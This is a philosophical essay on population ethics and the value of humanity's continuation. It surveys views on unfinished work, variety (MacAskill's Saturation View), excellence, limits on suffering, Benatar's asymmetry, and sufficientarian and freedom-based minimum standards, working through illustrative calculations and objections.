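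Knutzen argues that humanity's unfinished moral tasks, such as creating a just global community, give people no reason to keep humanity going. Justice requires that if there are people, their institutions treat them fairly, and with no people there would be no unfair institutions. Similarly, feeding the hungry may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but it isn't a reason for there to be more people who need food. Finding out whether intelligent life exists elsewhere might be a reason to continue, because the discovery would be worth making and somebody has to be there to make it. Knutzen therefore looks to nonmoral goods, such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, to explain why the human story should go on.

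This is convincing for the relief of hunger, but less so for justice. Extinction would end slavery, but someone who has spent her life fighting slavery wants people to live in a free society. Parfit mentions people who count progress towards a wholly just world community, along with the sciences and the arts, among the great achievements that extinction would prevent. Knutzen can accept part of this, since he says that many worthy goals mix moral and nonmoral elements. But he would have to say that building a free society gives people a reason to keep humanity going only insofar as it is a great accomplishment or makes life worth living, not insofar as it ends a wrong.

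Knutzen also has to explain why progress matters if it doesn't make anyone better off. He considers people who hold up lights in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, though nobody will ever see it and the participants gain nothing. This seems pointless. He replies that science is different because it aims at something worth having, and people can share in it and care about how it turns out. He compares it to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they don't live to see. The reply is reasonable, but much of the appeal of a scientific discovery may come from imagining people who understand and enjoy it, and a defender of the total view can count that as welfare.

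To separate the two values, Knutzen imagines a long future with little cultural development and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. Both have the same average welfare, so the longer one has more in total. He thinks the shorter one is more meaningful, and that this gives people some reason to choose it. He doesn't say how strong that reason is, and allows that welfare might almost always outweigh it.

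### Once the work is finished

Knutzen describes the value of finishing humanity's work as bounded, because the work can be completed, whereas welfare can always increase. Oddly, this reason for keeping humanity in existence therefore weakens as humanity achieves more, which can change whether V or W is better. Suppose that completing science is worth 150 units, and that people would complete it in V but nobody would continue it in W. V then scores 1,050 and W scores 1,000. Now suppose people face the same choice after finishing two-thirds of the work, with the same amounts of welfare still to come. Only 50 units of progress remain, so V scores 950 and W, still at 1,000, is better.

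This reason for humanity to survive disappears when nothing is left to do. Knutzen accepts that extinction would then be no loss as far as unfinished business is concerned. This fits Bramble's utopia, where people have nothing left to discover or achieve and peacefully decide to have no children. The reason could also disappear before the work is finished. If scientists reached the limits of what human minds can understand, survival would no longer bring them closer to completing their work.

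Knutzen allows that humanity could take on new projects. But a reason to finish what people have begun is not a reason to begin something else, so a generation with no work left would need some other reason to start. Scientists also should not slow down to preserve humanity's reason for existing, since that reason was to reach the goal. These limits don't trouble Knutzen, because he offers his view as one part of the explanation of why extinction would be bad. Anyone who thinks extinction would still be bad after the last discovery has to appeal to something else, perhaps to goods like art that people can keep creating without ever finishing.

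## Variety and excellence as goods a future can lack

People might go on making art forever but only repeat the same few works, or make only mediocre ones. Many would think that either future lacked something, variety in the first case and excellence in the second, even if everyone in it were happy. Philosophers have tried to work out how much each of these goods matters.

### The monoculture problem

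MacAskill compares two worlds in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In Variety, a vast number of people have very good lives and differ enormously in physical form, personality, interests and accomplishments. Homogeneity has just as many people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, although Homogeneity has higher total and average welfare and perfect equality.

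This judgement conflicts with two principles that almost all prominent theories of population ethics satisfy. According to the Pareto principle, if the same individuals exist in two worlds, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, that world is better. According to Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare. Suppose for simplicity that Variety has three people, at welfare levels 10, 9 and 8.

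1. Raise everyone in Variety to level 10 without making their lives any more alike. By Pareto, this improved world is better than Variety.
2. Homogeneity has three people at level 10 too. By Anonymity, it is exactly as good as the improved world.
3. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

Someone who values variety will reject step 2, because under Anonymity only welfare levels matter, not what the lives are like. Pareto also needs a qualification, because if everyone in Variety switched to the same slightly better life, each would gain but the world would lose its variety. MacAskill therefore keeps both principles only for comparisons in which the kinds of life stay the same.

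No society has yet faced a clear choice between variety and welfare, since attempts to impose uniformity have usually made people worse off too. MacAskill thinks digital minds could change this. A future civilisation could search for the mind that produces the most welfare per unit of resources, then copy it perfectly. Almost every existing population axiology implies that the best future would consist of as many copies of that mind as resources allow. MacAskill calls this implication the Monoculture Problem. W, with its copies of one happy mind, is such a future.

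A richer theory of welfare might help a little. A commenter on MacAskill's follow-up post, also called *The Saturation View*, pointed out that relationships may be part of welfare, and that a relationship with your own clone may be worth less. The best future would then need communities of different people. But it could still consist of one community, or an improved Earth, copied over and over, which the commenter found much less troubling than copies of a single person.

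### Whether variety is good in itself

MacAskill gives four arguments that variety is intrinsically good. He first asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight so wonderful that people today would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. Another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so the universe is filled with that one and the first never happens. This seems to him a tremendous loss. Plato and Leibniz similarly thought that a perfectly good God would want creation to include many kinds of worthwhile life, not just the best kind.

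A reader of the forum version of *The Saturation View* reversed the example, using the worst possible torture and another that is very slightly milder. Few people would want the universe to alternate between them for the sake of variety. This objection is weaker than it seems, because variety among bad things might make a world worse. If so, a universe with only the milder torture is preferable both because the torture is milder and because there is less variety.

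If you could live for an extraordinarily long time, you would probably choose many different wonderful experiences over one perfect experience repeated endlessly, even if you were guaranteed never to get bored. Some utilitarians say that to compare two outcomes impartially, we should imagine living through every life in each of them. If they are right, a preference for variety within a life seems to apply to the world as a whole.

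However, it is hard to imagine repetition without boredom. A commenter on MacAskill's replies proposed removing the boredom by imagining that you don't remember having had the best experience before. The commenter would then choose that experience again every time. If someone would still want something different, boredom could not explain their preference, and such a preference is the kind of evidence MacAskill needs.

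He also argues that there is value in a good being realised at all. Michelangelo's *David* seems to have more value than any replica of it, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. Perhaps the same is true of experiences and lives. His fourth argument is that giving weight to variety helps to solve other problems in population ethics. Solving those problems is a reason to accept a theory, but it doesn't independently support the intuition about Variety and Homogeneity.

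MacAskill considers two ways to explain that intuition away. Variety may matter only because it helps people to explore, learn and live better. Or people may want variety as a hedge, because they are unsure what is valuable and a diverse future is more likely to contain some of it. He agrees that variety is often useful and that hedging is sometimes wise, but says that Homogeneity still seems worse to him even so. This gives people who don't share the intuition little reason to agree. Some forum readers think MacAskill counts variety twice, because any harm that sameness does to people is already included in their welfare, which the example stipulates is higher in Homogeneity.

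Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes the more ambitious claim that variety is useful because people need it to discover what is valuable. It draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought people need varied situations to develop their powers, and John Stuart Mill, who thought societies learn which lives are good through "experiments in living". This is a strong reason not to settle on one kind of life now, but it gives no reason to prefer Variety to Homogeneity if we already know how good each life is, as the example assumes.

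### How the Saturation View works

Long before MacAskill's draft, Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, had proposed that additional people add more value when the population is small than when it is large. A principle that looks only at numbers, though, treats a million copies and a million different people alike. MacAskill applies diminishing returns separately to each kind of experience. He compares possible experiences to the points on a colour wheel, which light up as more experiences of each kind come into existence. The calculation has five steps:

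1. Every experience belongs to a *type*, which depends on what it is like: joyful or awed, visual or auditory, simple or complex. Its level of welfare is not part of its type.
2. A measure of *distance* represents how similar any two types are. Together the types form a landscape.
3. Each good experience adds *intensity* at its own point in the landscape, in proportion to its welfare, and adds less at nearby points. Beyond a certain distance it adds nothing.
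4. A saturation function, φ, turns the intensity at each point into *illumination*. The function starts at 0, rises more and more slowly, and never goes above 1.
5. Each point has a cap, which is the most value available there. Multiply each point's illumination by its cap and add up the results across the landscape. Then do the same for bad experiences, and subtract.

The value of a world is ∫*C*(*s*)φ(*I*⁺(*s*))d*s* − ∫*C*(*s*)φ(*I*⁻(*s*))d*s*, where *C*(*s*) is the cap at point *s*, and *I*⁺(*s*) and *I*⁻(*s*) are the intensities of good and bad experience there. The caps add up to a finite total, so no world can be infinitely good.

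A simplified version leaves out distance and treats each type as entirely separate. If *x* units of welfare of one type are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), ten units of a single type are worth 10/11, or about 0.91, while one unit of each of ten types is worth 5. Suppose W has 1,000 units of one type and V has 900 units spread evenly over 90 types. W is worth just under 1, and would still be worth less than 1 with a million units, while V is worth about 82.

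The draft's own example reintroduces distance. It uses the same function, with nine types arranged in a three-by-three grid. Experiences of the central type are all barely good or barely bad and affect only their own cell. Experiences of the other eight types spread their welfare equally over their own cell and every neighbouring cell, including diagonal ones. MacAskill considers a world with two red experiences with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with 6 and a turquoise one with −4. We can place red in a corner, purple beside it in the middle of an edge, and turquoise in another corner.

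The red experiences total 8 units, split evenly across four cells, so they add 2 to each. The purple experience adds 1 to each of those four cells and to two others. Four cells therefore have an intensity of 3 and are worth 0.75 each, and two have an intensity of 1 and are worth 0.5 each, for a total of 4. The turquoise experience adds one unit of negative intensity to each of four cells, which subtracts 2, so the world is worth 2. A single type of experience can reach at most six cells, so Homogeneity is worth less than 6 however many copies it contains, while Variety can approach 9.

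Variety is a weighted consideration on this view. A second copy of a blissful experience is worth almost as much as the first, and more welfare can make up for some loss of variety. In extreme cases, though, the ceiling acts like a constraint, because no number of copies of one experience can match a sufficiently rich and varied world. Variety counts only through the experiences of beings with welfare, so the many species in E add nothing.

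The view also gives no special place to humanity. MacAskill thinks a future of joyful and diverse lives could still miss most of what is possible if every life were recognisably human in origin, with no alien or artificial forms of life. V might therefore be far from the best future, and humanity's descendants would have a reason to share the future with very different minds.

### Barely good lives and long shots

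To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the Saturation View must also assume that barely good experiences can light up only a limited part of the landscape, which MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement. In the nine-cell example, they can light up only the central cell, so a world containing only barely good experiences is worth less than 1. A world with 10^49 excellent experiences of each of the other eight types is worth almost 9. Adding 10^100 barely good experiences makes that world slightly better. The usual argument then spreads welfare equally until everyone is barely above zero. That step would remove the eight excellent types, so it need not be an improvement. Huemer's step from Middle to End can fail for the same reason.

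This rules out the claim that *every* excellent world is worse than some enormous world of barely good lives. Smaller excellent worlds may still be worse. In the nine-cell example, one experience at level 1 in a corner cell is worth 0.8 in total, while ten thousand at level 0.001 in the central cell are worth 0.91. A population of ten billion people, the size Parfit had in mind, might fill so little of the real landscape that enough barely good lives would be worth more.

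Low-welfare confinement is also open to dispute. MacAskill suggests that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, cannot be only barely good. He also defends the assumption because it leads to what he considers the right verdicts, since he thinks variety among barely good lives is not worth much. Forum readers called it ad hoc and asked why drab lives could not differ in as many ways as splendid ones. The point about insight is a good reply if we are counting experiences, but it fails for lives, because a life barely worth living can contain great joys and great miseries that nearly cancel out. MacAskill accepts that enough such lives could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones, and does not find this repugnant.

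He has a separate reason to count experiences rather than whole lives. If we counted lives, we might have to help someone with a very unusual life before someone worse off whose life resembled many others.

The ceiling also limits the expected value of a long shot. In the nine-cell example, even the best prize is worth less than 9, so a world certain to be worth 6 is better in expectation than any gamble that offers less than a two-thirds chance of a prize and otherwise nothing. On the total view, a large enough prize can justify any odds above zero.

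### Objections to the Saturation View

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that a change from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that the same objection applies to any value that isn't part of welfare, such as art or the natural world, so a strict version of Pareto rules out far more than his theory. He also suggests that, morally speaking, perhaps we are all living one life. Someone who chooses a varied life gives up the best possible moment at certain times, and he argues that this is no ground for complaint if the whole life is better.

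The comparison with art is a fair reply, although it won't persuade anyone who thinks only welfare counts. The idea that we share one life is much weaker, as Nozick's point about separate lives suggests. Nobody lives through the whole of Variety, so nobody gets to enjoy it the way a person enjoys a varied life.

Another complaint comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who worried that if a billion people had similar, moderately good lives, it could be better to give extra resources to one tycoon than to share them out. MacAskill accepts that this can happen if the tycoon's life is different in kind and not merely richer. He compares it to preferring an unequal world with great art to an equal world without any.

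The view also makes the value of a life depend on what exists elsewhere. If enough similar experiences have already occurred in ancient Egypt or a distant galaxy, a new one adds almost nothing. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, written with Geruso and Spears, Tarsney himself raises a similar objection to the view that a population's value is the sum of each generation's average welfare. On that view, they argue, the value of adding a life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant.

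MacAskill thinks his theory has this implication only in unusual cases. Each experience lights up a tiny part of the landscape, so most lives do not affect one another's value, and he can choose a saturation function that is nearly linear until a region is well lit. If someone had already created trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society, he thinks it would be natural to prefer something new. But as a forum reader replied, much of population ethics is about enormous numbers, so a theory that works well only with small ones has lost some of its advantage over the total view. We also cannot find out what is happening in distant galaxies, even if lives there affect the value of lives here.

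The problem could be acute in an infinite universe, because every region of the landscape might already contribute as much value as it can. On the simplest version of the theory, nothing anyone did could then make the world better. MacAskill admits that we may live in such a universe. He leans towards using infinitesimal numbers, so that each new good experience would still add an immeasurably small amount of value.

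It is also unclear why value should have a ceiling, since diminishing returns don't require one. If *x* units of a type were worth ln(1 + *x*), one unit in each of ten types would be worth 6.9, and ten units in one type only 2.4. Variety would still be better for the same number of units, but 1,024 units of the single type would be worth slightly more than the ten varied units, and more copies would always add value. MacAskill's main reason for a ceiling is that there is only so much terrain to light up. This is plausible if experiences come in a limited range of kinds, but it doesn't explain why each kind has a maximum value. For that he relies on the intuition that no number of copies could be better than some very rich and varied world. He openly chooses parts of the structure for the results they give, and Cosmos Institute objects that a map fitted to a theorist's intuitions will naturally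 give the results the theorist wanted.

MacAskill regards very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. If suffering saturates as happiness does, adding more of a kind that is already common hardly matters. In the simplified version, if a world already contains 99 units of one type of suffering, adding 900 more units of it makes the world worse by 0.009. Adding a single pleasant experience of a new type, at only 0.01 units, makes the world better by 0.0099, so doing both would improve it. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem.

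He could avoid this problem by letting suffering add up without limit, but then tiny probabilities of vast suffering would dominate every decision, and enough barely bad lives could outweigh any number of blissful ones. He could also set the limit on badness so high that extra suffering would count for little only with astronomical numbers of near-copies, but that would make the problem rarer without solving it. MacAskill argues that any theory with a limit on badness has a similar problem if we maximise expected value. Even so, the victims of the 900 extra units suffer just as much as if they were the first, and it is hard to believe that a slight new pleasure could make up for that.

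### Excellence

Perfectionists think excellence matters for its own sake. Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, distinguishes two forms of the theory. The broad form simply lists goods such as knowledge, virtue and difficult achievements, while the narrow form holds that these things are good because they develop capacities fundamental to human nature. Many of the same goods appear on Parfit's objective list of what makes a life go well. But as Mogensen explains, Hurka does not treat excellence as a kind of welfare, so a person can sacrifice one for the other. Achilles faces this choice in the *Iliad*, between a short life with glory and a long, contented one at home. Hurka has leaned towards the view that excellence is the only good but has not fully accepted it. If excellence is one good among others, it has to be weighed against them.

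Nobody can develop human capacities to a negative degree, so narrow perfectionism seems to have no equivalent of pain. A longer history could still contain less of what perfectionists value, depending on how we combine the excellence of different people and times. Suppose a short history has ten generations at an excellence of 80, and a longer one begins the same way but adds 89 generations at 40 and one at 95.

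| Rule | Short history | Long history | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all excellence | 800 | 4,455 | Long |
| Take the average | 80 | 44.55 | Short |
| Count only the highest | 80 | 95 | Long |

Mogensen finds averaging, or a rule that approximates it in large populations, much more plausible for excellence than for welfare. He points out that Francis Ford Coppola's film career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after the first two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now*, since later films could be good by ordinary standards and still lower the overall level of his work.

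At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a different reason to care about excellence, which is that the highest achievements in science, art and moral progress matter most, and these would come in future centuries. Mogensen takes this to mean that we should rank worlds by their single highest level of excellence. On this ranking, more history can never make things worse, but a world with one genius at 100 and everyone else at 0 is better than a world in which everyone reaches 99. Hurka attributes this rule to Nietzsche and rejects it. Rutherford, in *Nietzsche as perfectionist* (2018), argues that Nietzsche's texts do not support that reading.

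Hurka also discusses a single-peak principle, on which the first instance of an achievement, such as climbing a mountain or proving a theorem, is the most valuable and the value of repetitions falls to zero. If the range of possible achievements is limited, a very long history will eventually run out of new ones. Later generations then leave the overall value unchanged if we add up excellence, but lower it if we average.

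Mogensen concludes that perfectionism may justify an "Achillean preference" for a shorter human history, even when the longer future would be comfortable and contented. This depends largely on whether we can judge human history as we judge Coppola's career. His later films might spoil his career because we judge a career as one achievement. It is less natural to judge all of human history this way, and a dull twenty-fifth century would not diminish Mozart's achievements. Averaging also implies that a world with one brilliant person becomes worse if it gains a second who is only slightly less brilliant. These are good reasons to doubt that mediocre successors would make history worse, though they leave open how much such successors would add.

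Narrow perfectionism has a further difficulty over long periods, because human nature may change. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, humanity's descendants include the Eloi, who have evolved into small, simple creatures in a world without challenges. If excellence consists in fulfilling one's own nature, the Eloi may not fall short of it, and the loss of higher faculties would be no cause for regret. Broad perfectionism avoids this result, since knowledge and difficult achievements can stay on its list of goods even if no one can attain them any longer.

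Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986) comes closest to making excellence a constraint. Parfit imagines choosing between a hundred years of extremely high quality (the Century of Ecstasy) and an endless life with only slight pleasures (the Drab Eternity). He would choose the century, and thinks no amount of the drab life's value could be as good for him.

He then considers a similar claim about populations. In a series of changes leading towards the Repugnant Conclusion, each change makes the best-off people slightly worse off and brings much larger gains to an equal number of worse-off people. But the first change also eliminates Mozart's music, the next eliminates Haydn's, and later ones destroy Venice and Verona. Parfit suggests that losing something as good as Mozart's music makes the outcome worse, even when the change greatly benefits people overall. He would not say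 the same about changes later in the series, when the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*.

Parfit was unsure about the view that no amount of lesser goods could make up for the loss of the best, which seemed to him "at times, crazy". Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak, so it is hard to explain why no amount of Haydn could make up for the loss of Mozart. He kept considering the view because he could not see how else to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He also assumed that nobody in the outcomes he was comparing suffered greatly, and he denied that relieving or preventing such suffering could rank wholly below preserving or creating the best things in life.

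## Limits on suffering and minimum standards for lives

Parfit would not give the best things in life priority over relieving great suffering. Some philosophers go further and hold that the first requirement on any future is that it not contain certain things.

### From all suffering to the worst suffering

Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" and that people should aim to minimize avoidable suffering. Mogensen explains how these remarks suggest *negative utilitarianism*, a theory of value on which one outcome is worse than another if it contains more total suffering, however much happiness it contains. Popper later rejected this reading.

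On this theory, E is better than V if anyone in V ever has a headache. In 1958 R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone who goes on living will suffer at some point, so negative utilitarianism seems to imply that using the weapon would make the world better. Strictly, the weapon would have to kill animals too, because their suffering might continue or increase without us. Many philosophers think this implication refutes the theory.

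In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) examines a narrower view, here called the no-compensation view. On this view, happiness can outweigh headaches, but some lives contain such terrible suffering that adding even one makes the world worse, no matter how many happy lives are added with it. Mogensen does not endorse the view, but he shows that it is hard to avoid.

People often support a limit on suffering with Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose joy depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy room. Most citizens accept this, but a few walk away, and many readers sympathise with those who leave. Mogensen doubts that these readers think the child's misery outweighs the city's happiness. Walking away doesn't help the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness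 doesn't depend on her suffering, although rescuing her would destroy that happiness. He doesn't have the same reaction to this case. The story therefore supports a rule against using a person in this way better than it supports a view about which futures are better.

### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen's own argument for the no-compensation view has two main premises. Both concern lives that are barely bad, meaning only just not worth living.

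1. Some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, is worse than any number of barely bad lives.
2. However many happy lives we add to a population, adding enough barely bad lives alongside them makes the outcome worse overall.

He also assumes that we can always compare two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people who are the same in both outcomes make no difference to which is better.

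The first step extends premise 1 from ten billion tortured lives to one. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 barely bad lives. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than one tortured life plus 1,000 barely bad ones, which would be no worse than 2,000 barely bad lives. Repeating this step shows that ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion barely bad ones, which contradicts premise 1. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives.

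By premise 2, however many happy lives we add to a population, there is some number of barely bad lives that, if added with them, would make the outcome worse than adding no lives at all. Replacing those barely bad lives with one tortured life would make the outcome even worse. Therefore, no number of happy lives can make up for one tortured life.

The obvious objection is that extinction would be better, because the future will almost certainly contain such a life. Mogensen gives two reasons why this is less damaging than Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism. First, the level of suffering could be so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. Second, the view ranks populations without settling what people should do, so there may be separate reasons to preserve humanity, such as Frick's. The first reply has a serious drawback, though, because if the level is that extreme, the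 view gives no special weight to the torture that people have actually suffered.

Even if we reject the background assumptions and allow that some populations are impossible to compare, the argument still supports a seemingly much weaker conclusion, that no amount of happiness can make up for ten billion tortured lives. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people, so the expected number of tortured lives would stay below ten billion only if each person's risk were less than one in 10^18.

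Someone could instead reject premise 2 by adopting the two-part scores for higher and lower goods, on which no number of barely bad lives outweighs a good human life. Mogensen thinks this could affect how we judge the current world. About 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, and a cod may produce a million or more young, almost all of which die early. If these animals have barely bad lives, premise 2 suggests that their numbers could outweigh all human happiness. An optimist who rejects premise 2 can say that the best human lives still make the world good on balance.

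The total view rejects premise 1 and accepts that enough barely bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Many people find this as hard to believe as the Repugnant Conclusion, but there is a well-known argument for it.

### The spectrum argument

Suppose one person suffers for a year at intensity 100, which is torture. It seems worse for ten people to suffer for a year at intensity 99, and worse again for a hundred people to suffer for a year at 98. If we keep lowering the intensity by one and multiplying the number of people by ten, we reach 10^99 people suffering at intensity 1, which is no worse than a mild itch. If each step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, a year of itching for all these people is worse than a year of torture for one.

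Anyone who denies this must reject one of the steps and hold that, at some point, a tiny drop in intensity matters so much that no increase in the number of sufferers could outweigh it.

Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, compares arguments of this kind with a familiar puzzle. In the puzzle, 1,000 people stand in a line. The first is 2.5 metres tall, and each person after that is a millimetre shorter than the one before. One millimetre never seems to make the difference between tall and not tall, yet the last person, at about 1.5 metres, is not tall. On one standard account of vagueness, there is a cut-off somewhere, but no fact about exactly where.

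Thomas then constructs a spectrum argument that clearly fails because of vagueness. One pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has greater total intensity. A slightly weaker pleasure that lasts twice as long always seems to outdo the original. Repeating this step eventually leads to a barely noticeable pleasure, which can't outdo an ecstatic one because it is never ecstatic. So one of the steps must fail, at the vague boundary of "ecstatic". A defender of the no-compensation view can treat "extreme suffering" in the same way.

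This explains why every step looks convincing even if one of them is wrong, but it does not make the jump any smaller. Little depends on whether we call a borderline person tall, whereas one person just past the threshold of extreme suffering would outweigh any number of people just short of it.

Another reply, from Vinding (2020) in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, is that the special badness need not begin when, for example, a hot object reaches a certain temperature. We can define extreme suffering by how the experience feels, and a small rise in temperature might change the feeling a great deal. This is a fair point about temperature, but the argument above already lowers the felt intensity by small steps.

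The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexicality* points out that we already accept one such jump, since a very slightly bad experience is worse than any number of perfectly neutral ones. But neutral experiences contain nothing bad, so adding more of them makes no difference. A mild itch is bad, so it is harder to see why the badness of many itches should never add up.

The defender could also let the number of lives matter for both extremely bad and mildly bad lives. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* describes one option, on which enough extremely bad lives are worse than any number of mildly bad ones, even if a single extremely bad life is not. Suppose each tortured life counts as −30, while the combined badness of mildly bad lives approaches 100 but never reaches it. Enough mildly bad lives are then worse than three tortured lives, but no number of them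 is worse than four. If the limit on combined badness falls only slightly with each drop in intensity, no single drop has to make a dramatic difference. But this option gives up Mogensen's assumption that people who are the same in both outcomes make no difference to the comparison. It also brings back MacAskill's "cheap suffering" problem.

Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a theory that softens the jump differently. As Mogensen explains it, a difference in what is deep and important takes priority only if it is big enough. Suppose that it must exceed 10 units, and that each smaller difference counts for 100 units of minor discomfort. One unit of deep harm to one person is then worse than a total of 99 units of minor discomfort spread across other people. If the discomfort totals 1,000 units, neither outcome is better. Deep harm outweighs any amount of minor discomfort only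 if it totals more than 10 units. This is the most promising reply, because one person whose harm only just counts as deep no longer outweighs everything else, but in many choices the theory ranks neither outcome as better.

### Benatar's asymmetry

The South African philosopher David Benatar concludes that it would be better if humans and all other conscious life went extinct, but his argument does not treat any kind of suffering as special. He holds that when someone never exists, the absence of their pain is good, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. On his view, since every life contains some pain, coming into existence always has disadvantages and no advantages compared with never existing.

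Mogensen grants Benatar's two claims but questions what follows from them. His example is Csaba, who might live one of two lives or never exist.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Never exists | – | – |
| Mild life | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed life | 5 | −1 |

Benatar thinks a life without suffering, such as the mild life, is "neither a harm nor a benefit" compared with never existing. But the mixed life seems better for Csaba than the mild one, because four extra units of happiness more than make up for the later pain. If so, the mixed life can't be worse for him than never existing. Benatar could say that pain is never worth undergoing for greater happiness at another time, but hardly anyone lives as if that were true.

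He could also say that the lost pleasure counts when we compare two lives, since Csaba exists in both, but not when we compare a life with never existing. That fits his asymmetry, but it makes the value of the mixed life depend on what we compare it with, which is a considerable weakness in a view meant to show that nobody should be born.

A similar comparison helps defenders of the procreation asymmetry, whose view is also accused of favouring extinction. Suppose Afryea lives at level 5, and we could add either two people at level 1 each, or one at −1 and one at 5. The second addition seems better, since one person is four units better off than in the first and the other is only two units worse off. Neutrality implies that the first addition doesn't make the world worse, so the second doesn't either, even though it includes a life not worth living.

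### Minimum standards

A ban on torture would still allow a future in which everyone was poor and powerless. Sufficientarians hold that people should have *enough*, which they define by a threshold. Harry Frankfurt wanted as many people as possible to be above it. Roger Crisp gave absolute priority to people below it and also cared how far below they were.

These theories usually take the population as given. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, let it vary. They first compare two populations by adding up how badly people below the threshold fare, and consider everyone else only if there is a tie. They also use a critical level, the level of welfare at which adding a life is neutral, and prove that it can't be below the threshold.

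To see why, suppose the threshold is 10 and the critical level is 5. Adding someone at 8 would be an improvement among people below the threshold. If she later rose to 20, that improvement would no longer count in the part of the comparison that has priority, so the world would be worse even though she was better off and nobody was worse off.

Anyone below the threshold must therefore make the world worse, and no number of people above it can compensate. If the threshold is 10, adding a billion people at level 100 and one person at level 9 makes the world worse. Bossert and colleagues show that their theory can avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and a version of the sadistic one, but only if the threshold is exactly zero. With that threshold, a single life that falls just short of being worth living outweighs any number of wonderful lives, which is stricter than the no-compensation view.

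Martha Nussbaum bases her minimum standard on what people are able to do and be. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes capabilities in ten central areas that a society needs before it can claim to be even minimally just. A capability requires both developed abilities and real opportunities, so a legal right to speak is not enough for someone who never had the chance to learn. Nussbaum (2014) treats these capabilities as entitlements that all citizens can claim up to a specified threshold, so making other people richer or happier does not excuse leaving someone below it.

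An entitlement needs someone to hold it, though, and Watene (2013), in *Nussbaum's Capability Approach and Future Generations*, argues that future generations raise problems for several parts of Nussbaum's theory, including its threshold of dignity. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons", and so have at least some rights now. This would help explain why it is wrong to leave them a ruined planet. But if everyone decided to have no children, future people would no longer be expected, and it is hard to see whose rights the decision would violate.

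### Freedom for people who may never exist

In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) proposes freedom as a standard for the long-run future. On his account, people are free to do something if they are actually able to do it, and they have more freedom overall when they have more and better options. Since nobody knows what people will want in a thousand years, he thinks it makes sense to leave them able to pursue many different things. Protecting that freedom can justify limiting freedom now, for example by restricting emissions that would leave later generations with far fewer options.

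Schmidt distinguishes respecting freedom from promoting it, much as Pettit distinguishes honouring a value from promoting it. Respecting freedom requires us to ensure that future people have sufficient freedom and not to severely reduce their freedom without justification. Schmidt assumes that respect gives us no reason to create free people, so it gives us only a weak reason to prevent extinction, which is that people might lack sufficient freedom during the final collapse. Promoting freedom gives us a much stronger reason, since Schmidt assumes that it is good to create people who will have a lot of it. He quotes Bruce Tonn's claim that premature extinction would leave "no options at all for future generations".

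The standards give very different verdicts on an empty future.

| Standard | If someone falls below it | If nobody exists |
|---|---|---|
| Get as many people as possible above the threshold | Others above it can make up for this | The worst result |
| Give absolute priority to people below the threshold | Nothing above it can make up for this | Nobody is below it |
| Secure everyone's central capabilities | An injustice | Nobody has a claim |
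| Respect freedom | A wrong to that person | Nobody is wronged |
| Promote freedom | A loss that more freedom elsewhere can outweigh | All future freedom is lost |

A future with no one in it meets the standard "everyone must have enough", because no one in it has too little. Kyllönen's *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* sketches a theory with two thresholds, one for how well individual members of a species flourish and another for populations. If the second threshold required a population to exist, an empty future would fail it. But that requirement would need its own justification, because the reasons for giving people enough don't explain why there should be people.

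Promoting freedom supplies such a reason, but most measures of freedom never go below zero, so adding a million prisoners with almost no options could increase the total. Schmidt suggests that adding a person might count as an improvement only if that person's freedom is well above zero. He also defends freedom only as a means to other things, such as agency and learning. Anyone who treats freedom as a final value also needs to argue that a future without it is worse even if people get everything else they would have used it for.

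### When avoiding suffering conflicts with survival

Suppose one person in V suffers extreme torture, but V's total is still 900. V then violates the requirement that a future contain no extreme suffering, while E violates the requirement that a future contain valuers. If these are the only options, nobody can satisfy both requirements. Anyone deciding whether humanity should continue normally faces this conflict, since a long history without a single tortured life is very unlikely.

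The conflict is less severe if both requirements are limits on actions. "Do not torture anyone" and "do not end humanity" are compatible, because people can obey both by having children and not torturing anyone. But these rules don't cover torture that others will commit, or terrible diseases.

One solution is to rank the requirements. If avoiding extreme suffering comes first, one tortured life is enough to make E better than V, however happy everyone else is. If survival comes first, humanity should continue even in M, the future of misery. Either ranking settles every case, but the result is terrible in the cases that matter most to its critics.

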